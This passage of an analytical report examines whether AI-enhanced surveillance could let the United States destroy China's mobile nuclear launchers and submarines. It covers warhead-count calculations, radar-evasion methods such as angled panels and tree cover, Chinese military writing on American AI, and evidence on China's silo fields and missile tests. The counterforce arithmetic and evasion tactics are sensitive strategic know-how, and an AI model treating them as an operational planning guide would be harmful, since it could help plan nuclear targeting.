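| 90 km/h | 40 to 80 | 800 to 1,600 | 4,960 to 9,920 |

Li thought a speed of 90 kilometres an hour would be technically difficult. Even at that speed, the 1,632 warheads of this type that the United States had on submarines in 2007 were enough to destroy all 20 launchers. Li concluded that mobility alone would not protect a small force if the attacker knew where every launcher was. The last column extends the calculation to the 2025 count. At 40 kilometres an hour, an attack on 124 launchers would take about 1,000 to 2,000 warheads, and the United States has about 1,370 on ballistic missiles to cover all its targets worldwide. Building more launchers has by itself made China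 considerably safer.

The number of warheads also grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. If the sighting were 14 minutes old when the missile left the submarine, the launcher would have had twice as long to move, and the attacker would need about 32 warheads instead of eight. How quickly analysts process an image can therefore matter as much as its quality.

Glaser and Fetter assume an easier target than Li does. They think a launcher seen driving down a highway would have few chances to turn off, so a few to a dozen warheads would probably destroy it. They estimated that destroying the 25 launchers China then had for its longer-range DF-31A missiles would take 100 to 300 nuclear weapons if all the launchers were moving, and as few as 25 if all were parked.

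An attacker might also target the places launchers fire from instead of the launchers themselves. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, writes that Chinese missiles can be fired only from sites that crews have surveyed beforehand. If so, destroying every site would make even undiscovered launchers unusable. American analysts using commercial satellite photographs have identified many likely sites, which have a distinctive loop for turning the vehicle round. Glaser and Fetter think it highly likely that crews can now use satellite navigation to launch from unprepared ground, though preparation would take somewhat longer. Their conclusion that the mobile force would survive depends on this ability.

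### Keeping a launcher in view

Sceptics of counterforce often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft flew about 1,000 sorties to hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Iraq had about 30 launchers and fired 88 missiles, and the Americans could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. The Iraqis shortened their launch preparations, avoided radio signals and put out decoys. China is far larger than Iraq and has much better air defences.

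Glaser and Fetter point out that the comparison with Iraq's Scuds also overstates, in some ways, how hard Chinese missiles would be to destroy. A DF-31A missile is ten times as heavy as a Scud, and a column of support vehicles travels with its launcher. American forces sometimes spotted Scud launchers, but not precisely enough to hit them with conventional weapons. Nuclear weapons would require less precision. The United States had not looked for Iraqi hiding places before the war, whereas it has probably studied Chinese ones for years.

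Li examined the main American proposal for tracking launchers, a constellation of 21 radar satellites at an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres. Radar works at night and through cloud, and it can detect moving vehicles because motion changes the frequency of the returning signal. Each satellite would watch a given place for about 13 minutes before the next took over. The United States wanted to follow a launcher from when it left its garrison until it returned, but Li found several ways it could evade tracking.

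One way to hide a mobile launcher from radar satellites is to use roads with something tall beside them. If three-storey buildings stand three metres from the launcher, the radar can detect it only when the satellite is at least 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also can't detect anything almost directly below it, which rules out angles of 70 degrees or more. That leaves less than a one in four chance of detecting the launcher. Hills give similar cover, and rows of trees on both sides hide it almost completely.

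A launcher also disappears when it drives at right angles to the radar's line of sight, because its distance from the satellite hardly changes. Li calculated that a launcher travelling at 20 kilometres an hour would be invisible for 36 to 100 seconds, long enough to move 200 to 560 metres. If this happened at a busy junction, the radar's operators could not tell which of the vehicles that reappeared was the launcher.

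The cheapest countermeasure may be to enclose the launcher in flat panels, which would send most of the radar signal away from the satellite. Li calculated that the United States would then need 50 satellites instead of 21 if the panels cut the launcher's radar reflection to a fifth, 200 if they cut it to a fiftieth, and more than 2,000 if they cut it to the theoretical limit. Li concluded that the contest between hiding and tracking did not favour the United States, but that neither country could be fully confident of winning it.

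Glaser and Fetter estimated that useful radar coverage of China would cost the United States $100 billion or more, and Congress had decided in 2005 that such a system was too expensive. They took small camera satellites more seriously, since companies were starting to build and launch some for about $100,000 each. A large fleet could photograph the whole Earth almost continuously, though only by day and in clear weather. China could respond with tunnels, decoys and more launchers, but the satellites' low price would make it harder for China to win that contest. The United States could also use intercepted radio signals, which had some success in finding Soviet mobile missiles, though China could reduce the risk by sending messages over land lines or in very short bursts.

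### Submarines

A submarine force can look safer than it is, because sinking one submarine destroys all the missiles it carries. Suppose a country has six submarines with 12 missiles each, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each submarine. On average, about seven missiles would survive, but the attacker would have a 53 per cent chance of sinking all six submarines. If the 72 missiles were on separate trucks, each with a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 2,000.

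Glaser and Fetter judged China's Jin-class submarines highly vulnerable. The submarines were reportedly about as noisy as Soviet submarines of the 1970s, and they would have to sail for almost two weeks, through narrow straits, before their JL-2 missiles could reach the continental United States. Lieber and Press note that during parts of the Cold War the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

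Glaser and Fetter suggested that China could keep its submarines in the Bohai Sea or Yellow Sea, where its own forces could protect them, if it had a missile with a range of 10,000 to 12,000 kilometres. If the Pentagon is right that the submarines now carry the JL-3 missile, this is becoming a practical option. To find them there, the United States would have to get vessels or sensors into waters that the Chinese navy defends. Better software for recognising a submarine's sound would help only after the sensors were in place.

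### How many warheads would arrive

Glaser and Fetter combined these estimates to see whether the United States could meaningfully limit the damage from Chinese retaliation. Their damage thresholds ranged from ten medium-sized warheads hitting ten cities to the American Cold War standard of 40 equivalent megatons, enough to kill about 20 per cent of the US population. An equivalent megaton adjusts a warhead's yield for the area it would devastate, so a 300-kiloton warhead counts as about 0.45 equivalent megatons.

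Glaser and Fetter assumed that a US strike would destroy China's 20 or so silos but that its 25 mobile missiles would survive. With 80 per cent reliability, 20 of those missiles would launch. If the United States fired two interceptors at each, about ten warheads would still hit it, and more would arrive if China used decoys or attacked the American radars. The United States could keep the damage well below the upper threshold but not below the lower one. Glaser and Fetter expected that it would no longer be able to stay below even the upper threshold as China approached 100 mobile missiles, which they thought would happen by 2030.

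China passed that number early. By the 2025 count, its 124 mobile launchers can carry about 180 warheads of 425 kilotons. If all of them survived, Glaser and Fetter's method would give about 80 equivalent megatons before any interception, twice the upper threshold. If half survived, the total would still be about 40. To limit China's retaliation to ten warheads, with K at 0.9 and no Chinese decoys, the United States would have to locate about 95 per cent of the launchers. This calculation excludes China's silos and submarines.

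How much of China's force would survive also depends on how much warning China has. Glaser and Fetter cite estimates by RAND, an American research organisation, that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would have survived an American first strike in 2017 if China's forces were on low alert, and 41 to 72 if they were on high alert. For 2003, the estimates were 6 and 15. Kristensen (2026) cites American intelligence reports that some of China's land-based missiles reach a higher state of readiness during exercises.

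Glaser and Fetter considered only attacks during a severe crisis or a war, because they found a surprise attack in peacetime implausible. In their scenarios, China's mobile missiles survive because crews have already fitted the warheads and left the garrisons. Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) applies a stricter test, counting retaliation as assured only if some weapons would survive an attack without warning on forces at their ordinary level of alert. It modelled a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that in all three cases China's ability to retaliate was far from assured.

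Wu's result suggests that China's planners had good reason to worry about a disarming strike long before anyone could search satellite images with deep learning. But China accepted this weakness for decades, and Wu concludes that its leaders set a very low standard for effective deterrence. They relied on what Wu calls first-strike uncertainty, meaning that an attacker could not be sure of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons.

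Analysts disagree about how much certainty an attacker needs. Wu quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who thought a successful attacker would need a kill rate close to 100 per cent and that "anything less is not good enough for safety". That is persuasive for a leader who could choose peace instead, but Glaser and Fetter describe a president who believes that a massive Chinese attack is probably coming anyway. That president would compare the full attack with the one China could still launch after an American strike, and might prefer a strike that was far from perfect.

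### What AI could change

The chance of locating a launcher (L) is the chance that it is in the open, that analysts recognise it and that they track it until the weapon lands. Suppose the chances of these are 80, 70 and 80 per cent. L is then about 45 per cent, and with K at 0.9, about 60 launchers out of 100 survive. If AI raised both recognition and tracking to 95 per cent, L would rise to 72 per cent and 35 would survive. If it made both perfect, 28 would still survive, 20 of them in tunnels and 8 that were targeted but not destroyed. An attacker could try to collapse the tunnel entrances and trap the missiles inside, as Wu points out, but it would first have to know where the entrances were.

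AI could help most directly with image recognition, since satellites produce far more images than people can examine. "The data is huge, and that's just one of the challenges," Lieber told Inside Science. But false alarms would make the results hard to act on. Suppose satellites photograph 100 launchers and a million ordinary heavy lorries, and software recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 lorries, and an attacker would not have enough warheads to strike them all.

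**Data fusion**, which combines data from several sensors, could remove most of these errors. If a second, unrelated sensor made mistakes at the same rate, both would mistake only about one lorry for a launcher, and the attacker would still identify about 98 of the launchers. Fusion software could also help find the vehicle that Li's radar loses at a junction, by comparing its appearance, route and radio signals with those of the vehicles that reappear. But a defender who knows which signals the software uses can build decoy lorries that give off the same ones.

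**Revisit rate**, or how often a satellite passes over the same place, depends on the number of satellites. AI can choose where to point them and shorten the analysis from hours to minutes, but it cannot supply images that no satellite took. Cheaper satellites and better software therefore make each other more useful. Fast analysis is of little use if the images are a day old, and better software helps analysts keep up with more frequent images.

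Submarine detection might improve if software could pick out faint sounds or combine readings from many sensors. Uncrewed vessels could follow submarines for long periods, and Horowitz and colleagues mention them as a possible threat to missile submarines.

**Missile defence** poses a similar recognition problem, because an interceptor has to distinguish a warhead from the debris and decoys beside it. Glaser and Fetter doubt that the United States could do this against China, which could disguise its warheads as decoys. China could also explode a nuclear weapon in space. Glaser and Fetter calculate that a one-megaton burst 400 kilometres up would disturb a region about 440 kilometres across, and some American radars could not track warheads behind it. Golden Dome would add many more interceptors, but if sensors cannot identify the real warheads, many of those interceptors would hit decoys.

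AI does not shorten a missile's flight time. During the 14 minutes in Li's example, a launcher can drive into a tunnel or, if its crew has nearly finished preparing, fire. An attacker could use weapons that can be redirected in flight, but fielding them depends on engineering and cost as well as software.

Surviving missiles also need an order to launch, a requirement the survivor formula leaves out. If an attack cut off China's leaders from their forces, even launchers the attacker had not found might not fire. This would be the most serious shared failure. Glaser and Fetter describe three remedies they think China could adopt: mobile command posts, authority for lower commanders to launch on their own, and launch on warning. Giving lower commanders that authority makes an unauthorised launch more likely, and launch on warning risks a launch in response to a false alarm.

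### Could AI make a disarming strike feasible?

Lieber and Press, who make the general case, accept that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge, but see steady improvement in radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and how quickly commanders receive data. They think the strongest countries will keep their forces safe, while weaker ones with small arsenals will struggle to. They list AI among several technologies that add to the effect of better accuracy and sensing.

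The blogger pimpale makes a more ambitious argument in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a qualitative 2026 essay that does not calculate how many weapons would survive. It describes a country with a large lead in AI in the mid-2030s. AI would do much of the design work on satellites, sensors and interceptors, making them cheap enough to deploy in huge numbers, including perhaps 100,000 interceptors in space. The country would attack without warning, while most of its rival's launchers were in their garrisons. The essay estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could gain this capability in two to five years, faster than its rival could adapt.

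Some of the essay's assumptions about software now look cautious. It predicts that AI will complete tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. However, according to the essay, experiments and manufacturing would eventually limit the pace of progress, present missile defences are grossly inadequate, and defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

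*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that recent Israeli and Ukrainian attacks on unhardened strategic weapons, some of them nuclear-capable, show that it is becoming harder for strategic forces to survive. It also argues that China still has a survivability problem despite its build-up, partly because silos offer poor protection against a disarming strike. The attacks show what large numbers of precise weapons can do to targets that the attacker has found. But an attacker in a conventional war can miss some targets and try again the next day.

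Glaser and Fetter give the strongest reply to the general case. They argue that the outcome depends mostly on what China does, because the measures it needs to protect its missiles are within its reach and cheaper than the American systems needed to overcome them. Wu (2019), in the abstract of a talk, also thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's wealth and technical ability. Even if both judgements are right, search could improve faster than hiding for a time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes search and hiding as evolving together, so an estimate that was right in 2016 may not be right now.

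By late 2026 the public evidence supported parts of the case that a disarming strike could work. Missiles can destroy most silos that still contain their weapons, and satellite images can reveal garrisons, launch sites and sometimes launchers. Stronger evidence would come from a test in which a system tracked nearly all of a country's dispersed launchers for days while their crews tried to evade it. No government has published the results of such a test, and a government that had succeeded would have reason to keep it secret, because its rival would change its methods if it found out.

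The scholars also reach opposite policy conclusions from the same technical trends. Lieber and Press want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons. They expect an arms race whatever the United States does, because conventional war requires the same sensors and precise weapons. Glaser and Fetter want the United States to stop trying to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack, because the benefit is small and the attempt would make both sides quicker to act in a crisis.

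Li also saw a danger in merely claiming to be able to track China's mobile missiles. In 2007 Li thought China could move the missiles in peacetime without their warheads, as long as its leaders believed it could hide them. If American officials convinced those leaders that satellites could follow every launcher, China might put warheads on the missiles and keep them there, even if the claim were false.

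## What Chinese researchers write about American AI

Whether China builds more weapons in response to American technology depends partly on what people in China think the technology can do. Chinese officers, engineers and academics publish a great deal on the subject, mostly in Chinese, and several groups of foreign scholars have read it.

*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) found that Chinese strategists had grown more afraid of limited American nuclear use in a war. The paper attributes this fear to a shift in the region's balance of conventional forces and to the United States' development of lower-yield nuclear weapons. A country that can no longer be sure of winning a conventional war has more reason to threaten a small nuclear strike, and a smaller weapon makes the threat easier to believe.

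This fear is separate from the fear of a disarming strike but connected to it, because an American president would find a small strike less risky if American forces could destroy most of the missiles China might fire in reply. Fravel and colleagues also found that Chinese strategists increasingly saw American non-nuclear weapons as a threat to China's nuclear forces. They found only limited evidence that China had changed its nuclear strategy, but it was changing its forces to make sure it could retaliate, partly with anti-satellite weapons, cyberattacks and jamming that could target American missile defences. They call the result an entangled security dilemma, because one side's non-nuclear weapons raise the other's nuclear fears.

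Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University argued in 2018 that long-range precision strikes with conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces, according to *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, Alex Lewis Richter's 2025 Jamestown Foundation survey of Chinese writing. This worry does not depend on AI, but it is greater because AI could make such weapons better at finding their targets.

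### A decision in 90 seconds

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, a PLA research institute in Beijing, wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time the United States takes over a nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's account of a New York Times review by Chris Buckley, published on 23 November 2026. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* (2026) notes that the figure comes from a scenario, so it is not evidence that the United States has such a system.

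An incoming missile takes about 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, so the researchers may have meant the time the United States has to answer an attack. If so, 90 seconds would be very hard to achieve, because the president would have to decide before radar could confirm the satellite warning. Responding faster would not help the United States find Chinese missiles, but it would make an American false alarm more dangerous for China.

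The claim is more alarming if it describes an American decision to strike first. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China fears AI would let the United States attack as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the review.

By Li Bin's calculation, the United States would need about 34 warheads to destroy a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour if it spent 15 minutes deciding and lost sight of the launcher meanwhile. If it decided in 90 seconds, it would need about 10.

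Deciding faster doesn't shorten the launcher's head start if sensors follow the launcher while the president decides, because the head start then begins only when the tracking stops. A president planning a first strike could also give the order before the launchers came into view. Speed would most help a country with patchy tracking that launched an unplanned attack during a conventional war.

Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reports that the academy's researchers thought faster American decisions would force China's leaders to choose between launching on warning and risking the loss of their whole arsenal. This would directly link American AI to a more dangerous Chinese nuclear posture. But the other accounts of the review don't mention this choice, so it may be the newspaper's own interpretation.

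Sun Chenghao, who studies security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Buckley that these risks weigh quite heavily in China's strategic thinking. Sun said China had to assess whether, in an extreme case, the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. Sun did not say that the United States could already do this. UDN reports that the Rocket Force is also watching US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear missiles and has said it wants AI to improve its decision-making. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the newspaper thought such fears might make China less willing to limit its arsenal.

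### Tracking missiles and stopping them

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng set out the fear about mobile missiles in a 2018 report for Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarises. They argued that AI does enough harm if it weakens the credibility of retaliation, even without making a disarming strike certain, and that American work on tracking mobile launchers had already made China and Russia more worried. They expected leaders with a weakened deterrent to feel more pressure to strike first or to build more dangerous weapons to compensate. The resulting race could push states to deploy unsafe AI.

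Chen and Zhu suggested that the defender could attack the enemy's sensors, or use AI and deception to mislead them. They conceded that this could deepen the security dilemma by making misjudgement and accidental escalation more likely. A government whose satellites stop working during a crisis may well conclude that an attack has begun.

Chinese analysts also expect AI to strengthen American missile defence by improving warning and surveillance, according to *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026), a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. In this account, the United States could find Chinese launch sites on land and at sea, strike them with conventional or nuclear weapons, and intercept more of the surviving missiles. Force calculations have not settled whether it could do so.

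According to a March 2025 publication of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, cited by Richter, American use of AI in nuclear command raises the standard China's deterrent has to meet, so China will respond by making its missiles more mobile and better at getting through defences. Chinese researchers are here describing a security dilemma in which their own country reacts to an American action. Some of the studies in the New York Times review already look at how AI could help Chinese missiles evade interceptors.

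Chinese writers disagree about how much of a nuclear force AI would put at risk. A 2021 opinion article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and attack launchers, command posts and warning systems. A 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies* argued that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy hardened silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. Mountain caves and deep oceans would also protect many launchers and submarines.

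There is a similar dispute about submarines. Some Chinese analysts expect cheap underwater drones to watch the narrow passages that missile submarines use and then follow the submarines. Richter reports that an expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing attributed this interest to China's weak position, since it has fewer missile submarines than other powers and they perform worse. Sceptics reply that nobody could deploy enough drones to cover a wide stretch of sea.

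Both sides may be right about different places, since a navy needs far fewer drones to watch a strait than to search an ocean. Chinese authors also discuss China using such drones, which would give the US Navy the same worry.

### Attacks on nuclear command

A cyberattack could weaken China's deterrent by cutting off the order to fire, even if the United States had not found any launchers. In 2021, analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that AI could let attackers paralyse nuclear weapons systems so quickly that leaders would feel pressure to use their weapons. The victim would have little time to detect the attack, identify the attacker and raise the alarm. The analysts thought the danger was greater for a country that launches on warning.

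According to Richter, Chinese researchers think software could search a network for unknown weaknesses, and malicious code could rewrite itself to avoid detection. Some fear that terrorists or another state could break into a nuclear system to set two nuclear powers against each other. They treat the Bush and Obama administrations' cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme as an example of what China might face.

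The remedies Chinese researchers propose are duplicate networks, defences designed for each facility, and layouts that an intruder would find hard to map. AI can also help defenders look for their own weaknesses. Some of the researchers expect a continuing race in which each side finds flaws in the other's systems and repairs its own. Neither side could easily tell who was ahead, because it could not see the flaws the other had found but not used.

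### Confidence in deterrence and distrust of AI

Some Chinese researchers think AI could make nuclear war less likely. Chen and Zhu argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about a rival they distrust, and that stronger silos could offset some of the danger. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could help check compliance with arms control agreements and reduce errors in early warning. But Yuan cites the same article for the concern that neither side can see how the other's AI reaches its conclusions, which adds to the uncertainty in a crisis.

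Yuan finds that Chinese analysts are generally confident that deterrence will hold, because AI still has a limited role and nuclear states protect their forces by hardening, hiding and duplicating them. Most also see no clear sign that any nuclear state intends to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons. This account is calmer than the one in the New York Times review.

Chinese authors are much less confident about relying on AI themselves. According to Clubic, two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. Others point out that an enemy could expose or hide information to mislead a model, or plant faked recordings of a country's leaders. Some Chinese engineers have published technical papers on false alarms.

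The RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) found similar warnings. PLA authors wrote about "information cocoons", in which commanders see only what the system shows them and overlook other explanations. They also worried about systems that invent facts, and about errors so unlike human ones that users would not think to look for them.

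### Overrating the rival

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a 2020 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covered 58 journal articles written since 2016 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Most of the writers who discussed nuclear stability expected AI to weaken it by making miscalculation more likely or retaliation harder. Although the researchers knew how unreliable their own systems were, they tended to credit the US military with more advanced AI than public reporting supported, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate forecasts.

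CSET compared this with the Cold War "missile gap", when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The American systems that worried the Chinese authors most were an anti-ship missile, software for finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks, and tools for training and decision support. None of these was designed to find mobile launchers, so the authors' fears for China's nuclear forces were largely about systems the United States might develop later.

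Public reporting is an imperfect standard because it leaves out secret programmes. American military AI has advanced greatly since 2020, and Yuan mentions its part in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Chinese estimates that were once too high may now be closer to the truth. Chinese researchers also had a motive to exaggerate, since they often used the gap with the United States to justify more research and investment.

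Chinese researchers did not exaggerate China's progress. CSET found complaints about scarce data, a shortage of advanced chips, and personnel without the necessary technical skills or security clearances. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and looked closely at the 59 that discussed obstacles. These researchers doubted that the PLA could keep its networks secure, maintain communications in an intense war, or test AI well enough to trust it.

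Wang and colleagues found that writings from 2024 and 2025 still described data as a problem, particularly for underwater operations and air combat. China has not fought a major war for decades, so its military has little combat data, and neither money nor better chips will quickly change that. They also found concepts for using AI to speed up the steps from detecting a target to striking it, but no evidence of working applications.

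They also mention the "five incapables", the PLA's list of what its officers often struggle to do, which includes judging a situation and making decisions independently. Officers with these weaknesses would benefit most from a machine's advice but would also have the most trouble telling when it was wrong.

### How far the texts can be trusted

Four of the reviews say how many Chinese writings they covered.

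| Review | Writings covered | Period | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 journal articles | 2016–2020 | Authors expect AI to weaken nuclear stability and overrate American systems |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of them closely | 2020–2022 | Authors think the PLA is behind and doubt that AI is trustworthy |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles, from 16 journals and the news media | January 2024 to July 2025 | Authors concentrate on weapons and logistics and say little about escalation |
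| The New York Times, as reported by UDN | More than 100 studies | Recent, as of November 2026 | Authors fear that American AI could expose China's missiles |

The last two reviews are about the same size but reach quite different conclusions, probably in large part because they cover different publications. Wang and colleagues read mainly engineering journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an engineer improving a tracking algorithm has little reason to discuss nuclear deterrence. A journalist looking for writing on nuclear risk will find authors who worry about it. The newspaper's review is good evidence that the fear exists in military institutes, but not of how common it is.

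Wang and colleagues offer other explanations for the silence on escalation. PLA researchers may not be interested in the subject, may discuss it only in classified journals, or may leave it to civilians. Bresnick, however, found authors who feared that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war. According to CSET, many of them thought the escalation could become nuclear.

The surveys also overlap, so they draw on fewer Chinese sources than they appear to. Saalman and Yuan both rely on Chen and Zhu's 2018 report and on Zhang Dongdong's article, and Yuan and Richter both cite an April 2025 article by Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies. Saalman notes that Western writings and American weapons programmes shape the Chinese analyses, so an American scholar's argument that mobile missiles are becoming easier to find can turn up in a Chinese journal, where American readers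 may take it as new evidence of Chinese alarm.

Censorship affects what foreign analysts can read. Bresnick warns that authors may avoid opinions at odds with the Communist Party's position, and that the state can remove whole publications. Criticising the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treated an author's recommendations for improvement as indirect admissions of weakness. Many authors also have no access to secret programmes. But they were writing for Chinese specialists, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners. A Chinese academic interviewed by an American newspaper, by contrast, may hope to encourage American restraint.

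Zhao (2024) argues in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese specialists also think about nuclear weapons differently from Chinese leaders. Many of the specialists accept the Western idea that mutual vulnerability makes both an arms race and nuclear use less likely, but China's political leaders never have. The leaders use "strategic stability" to mean a stable overall relationship in which the United States accepts China's political system and respects what Beijing calls its core interests. A journal article about whether launchers would survive an attack may therefore be a poor guide to why Xi Jinping wants more launchers.

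The political scientist Fiona Cunningham, whose book on Chinese strategy draws on open sources and more than 200 interviews, is more optimistic about what outsiders can learn. In ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), Cunningham says that the PLA has to teach its own officers, and that China has to reveal something about its weapons to deter anyone. But outsiders cannot get China's actual war plans from open sources, and Cunningham thinks they can never know what the leaders were thinking when they made their choices.

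## What China has deployed: silos, submarines and warning sensors

Much of the best public evidence about China's nuclear forces comes from commercial satellite photographs, because Chinese censors can remove a journal article but cannot hide a construction site covering a thousand square kilometres of desert. Other evidence comes from missile tests, parades and the findings that American intelligence agencies choose to release.

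### The silo fields

China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts in March 2020, and outside analysts found them in satellite images the following year. The field near Yumen, in Gansu province, has 120 silos. The field near Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, has 110, and the Yulin field, west of the city of Ordos, has 90. Kristensen and colleagues also count about 30 new silos in central and eastern China for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuelled missile. China had 18 silos before construction began, and the 350 new ones outnumber Russia's silo-based intercontinental missiles.

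The number of new silos that contain missiles is less certain. According to the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China has probably loaded more than 100 of the 320 desert silos with missiles of the DF-31 family. Kristensen and colleagues searched satellite images from several commercial companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three fields. Both findings could be right, since crews might load a silo between satellite passes, and the Pentagon has unpublished intelligence.

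Photographs from April and May 2024 show covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for crews to load missiles beneath them. Kristensen and colleagues connect them with American intelligence reports that corruption had left some silos with faulty lids, so the crews were probably repairing or replacing the lids. If those reports were accurate, some silos that looked finished from above could not have launched a missile.

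The Pentagon estimates that China has 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles, counting silos and trucks, but only 400 missiles, which implies that many launchers are still empty. Construction continues at all three silo fields, and Kristensen and colleagues think the fields may be years from full operation.

China finished two tunnel complexes at Hami in 2022 and 2023, and has been digging another beside the probable headquarters at Yumen since early 2025. The tunnels could hold warheads, which would shorten the trip from storage to silo, but nobody outside China has confirmed what they are for.

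### Slower growth in warheads

American estimates of China's stockpile roughly tripled in four years, from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. In 2020 the Pentagon had expected the stockpile to double over ten years. The Pentagon reported slower production in 2024 without explaining why, and SIPRI's figures suggest that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026).

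The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Starting from 620 in January 2026, China would have to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by the beginning of 2030, or about 75 a year to reach it by the end. Either pace is roughly four or more times the 2025 rate, but a little below the average of about 100 a year between 2020 and 2024.

Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon made its projection by extending the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. Earlier American forecasts were often too high, and only the 2020 forecast was too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it forecast more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported that year.

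Fissile material is a looser limit on the size of China's arsenal. China probably has enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but it would need to make more plutonium to build many more. Two reactors at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian, could supply it. China says they are for civilian use. Both are behind schedule, with the first probably still in testing in 2025 and the second under construction.

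### Submarines, bombers and two missile tests

China displayed a full nuclear triad for the first time at a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025: land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and a missile carried by bombers. One vehicle carried a canister marked DF-31BJ. The J probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the Chinese military's word for a silo, which suggests that China is putting a version of the DF-31B in its desert silo fields.

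The air and sea parts of this triad are much weaker than the land part. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 20 H-6N bombers have a nuclear role, and these aircraft cannot reach the continental United States from China. The six missile submarines carry 12 missiles each. They are based in the South China Sea, and even the newer JL-3 missile would fall short of the continental United States from there. If fired from the Bohai Sea, in the north, it could reach the north-western states but not Washington, DC.

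Since 2021, the Pentagon has described the submarines' patrols as "near-continuous". Satellite images from 8 March 2026 show all six submarines in port, four at their base on Hainan island and two at a shipyard in the north, so none was on patrol that day. American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that submarines on patrol carry nuclear warheads, though nobody has confirmed it publicly. If they do, China has given its navy custody of warheads in peacetime, which it had long been reluctant to do.

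China has also fired two long-range missiles into the Pacific, after more than four decades in which it tested such missiles almost entirely over its own territory. The first, in September 2024, was a land-based missile that flew about 11,000 kilometres from Hainan and came down near French Polynesia. Unlike a test inside China, a flight of that length lets engineers check a missile at full range. The Pentagon thinks the launch was also practice for firing a missile to warn an enemy in wartime. Cheng cites the analyst Decker Eveleth's suggestion that the Rocket Force was simulating an early-warning counterstrike and showing Chinese leaders that it was reliable. The flight alone does not show which motive mattered most. The Pentagon identifies the missile as a DF-31B, while Cheng identifies it as a DF-31AG.

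The second was the submarine launch on 6 July 2026. Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026), in *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*, describe it as China's first launch of a submarine missile into international waters. They could not tell whether the missile was a JL-2 or a JL-3, because the two have the same shape and the published photographs show only open sea, with nothing to compare the missile's size against. A senior Taiwanese intelligence official identified it as a JL-2 fired from a surfaced vessel, according to Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*. If so, the test showed that an older missile works at its full range, but showed little about whether a submarine could stay hidden and fire from under water in a war.

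Warnings to shipping and aircraft suggest that China also planned a launch from the Bohai Sea that day but cancelled it. The United States and Japan received only a few hours' notice of the launch that went ahead. Beijing called that launch routine. Rodgers and colleagues doubt this and point out that Australia signed a defence treaty with Fiji the same day.

### What the satellites and radars can see

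China began work on missile warning in 1964, as part of a missile-defence programme that Mao ordered. Its engineers were running a large warning radar on a mountain in Hebei province by 1974, but the programme ended in 1982. CSIS reports that Chinese strategists have since worried about a "false negative", an attack that their sensors miss. American debates about warning have focused more on false alarms. By Schelling's reasoning, the Chinese concern would favour a more sensitive system.

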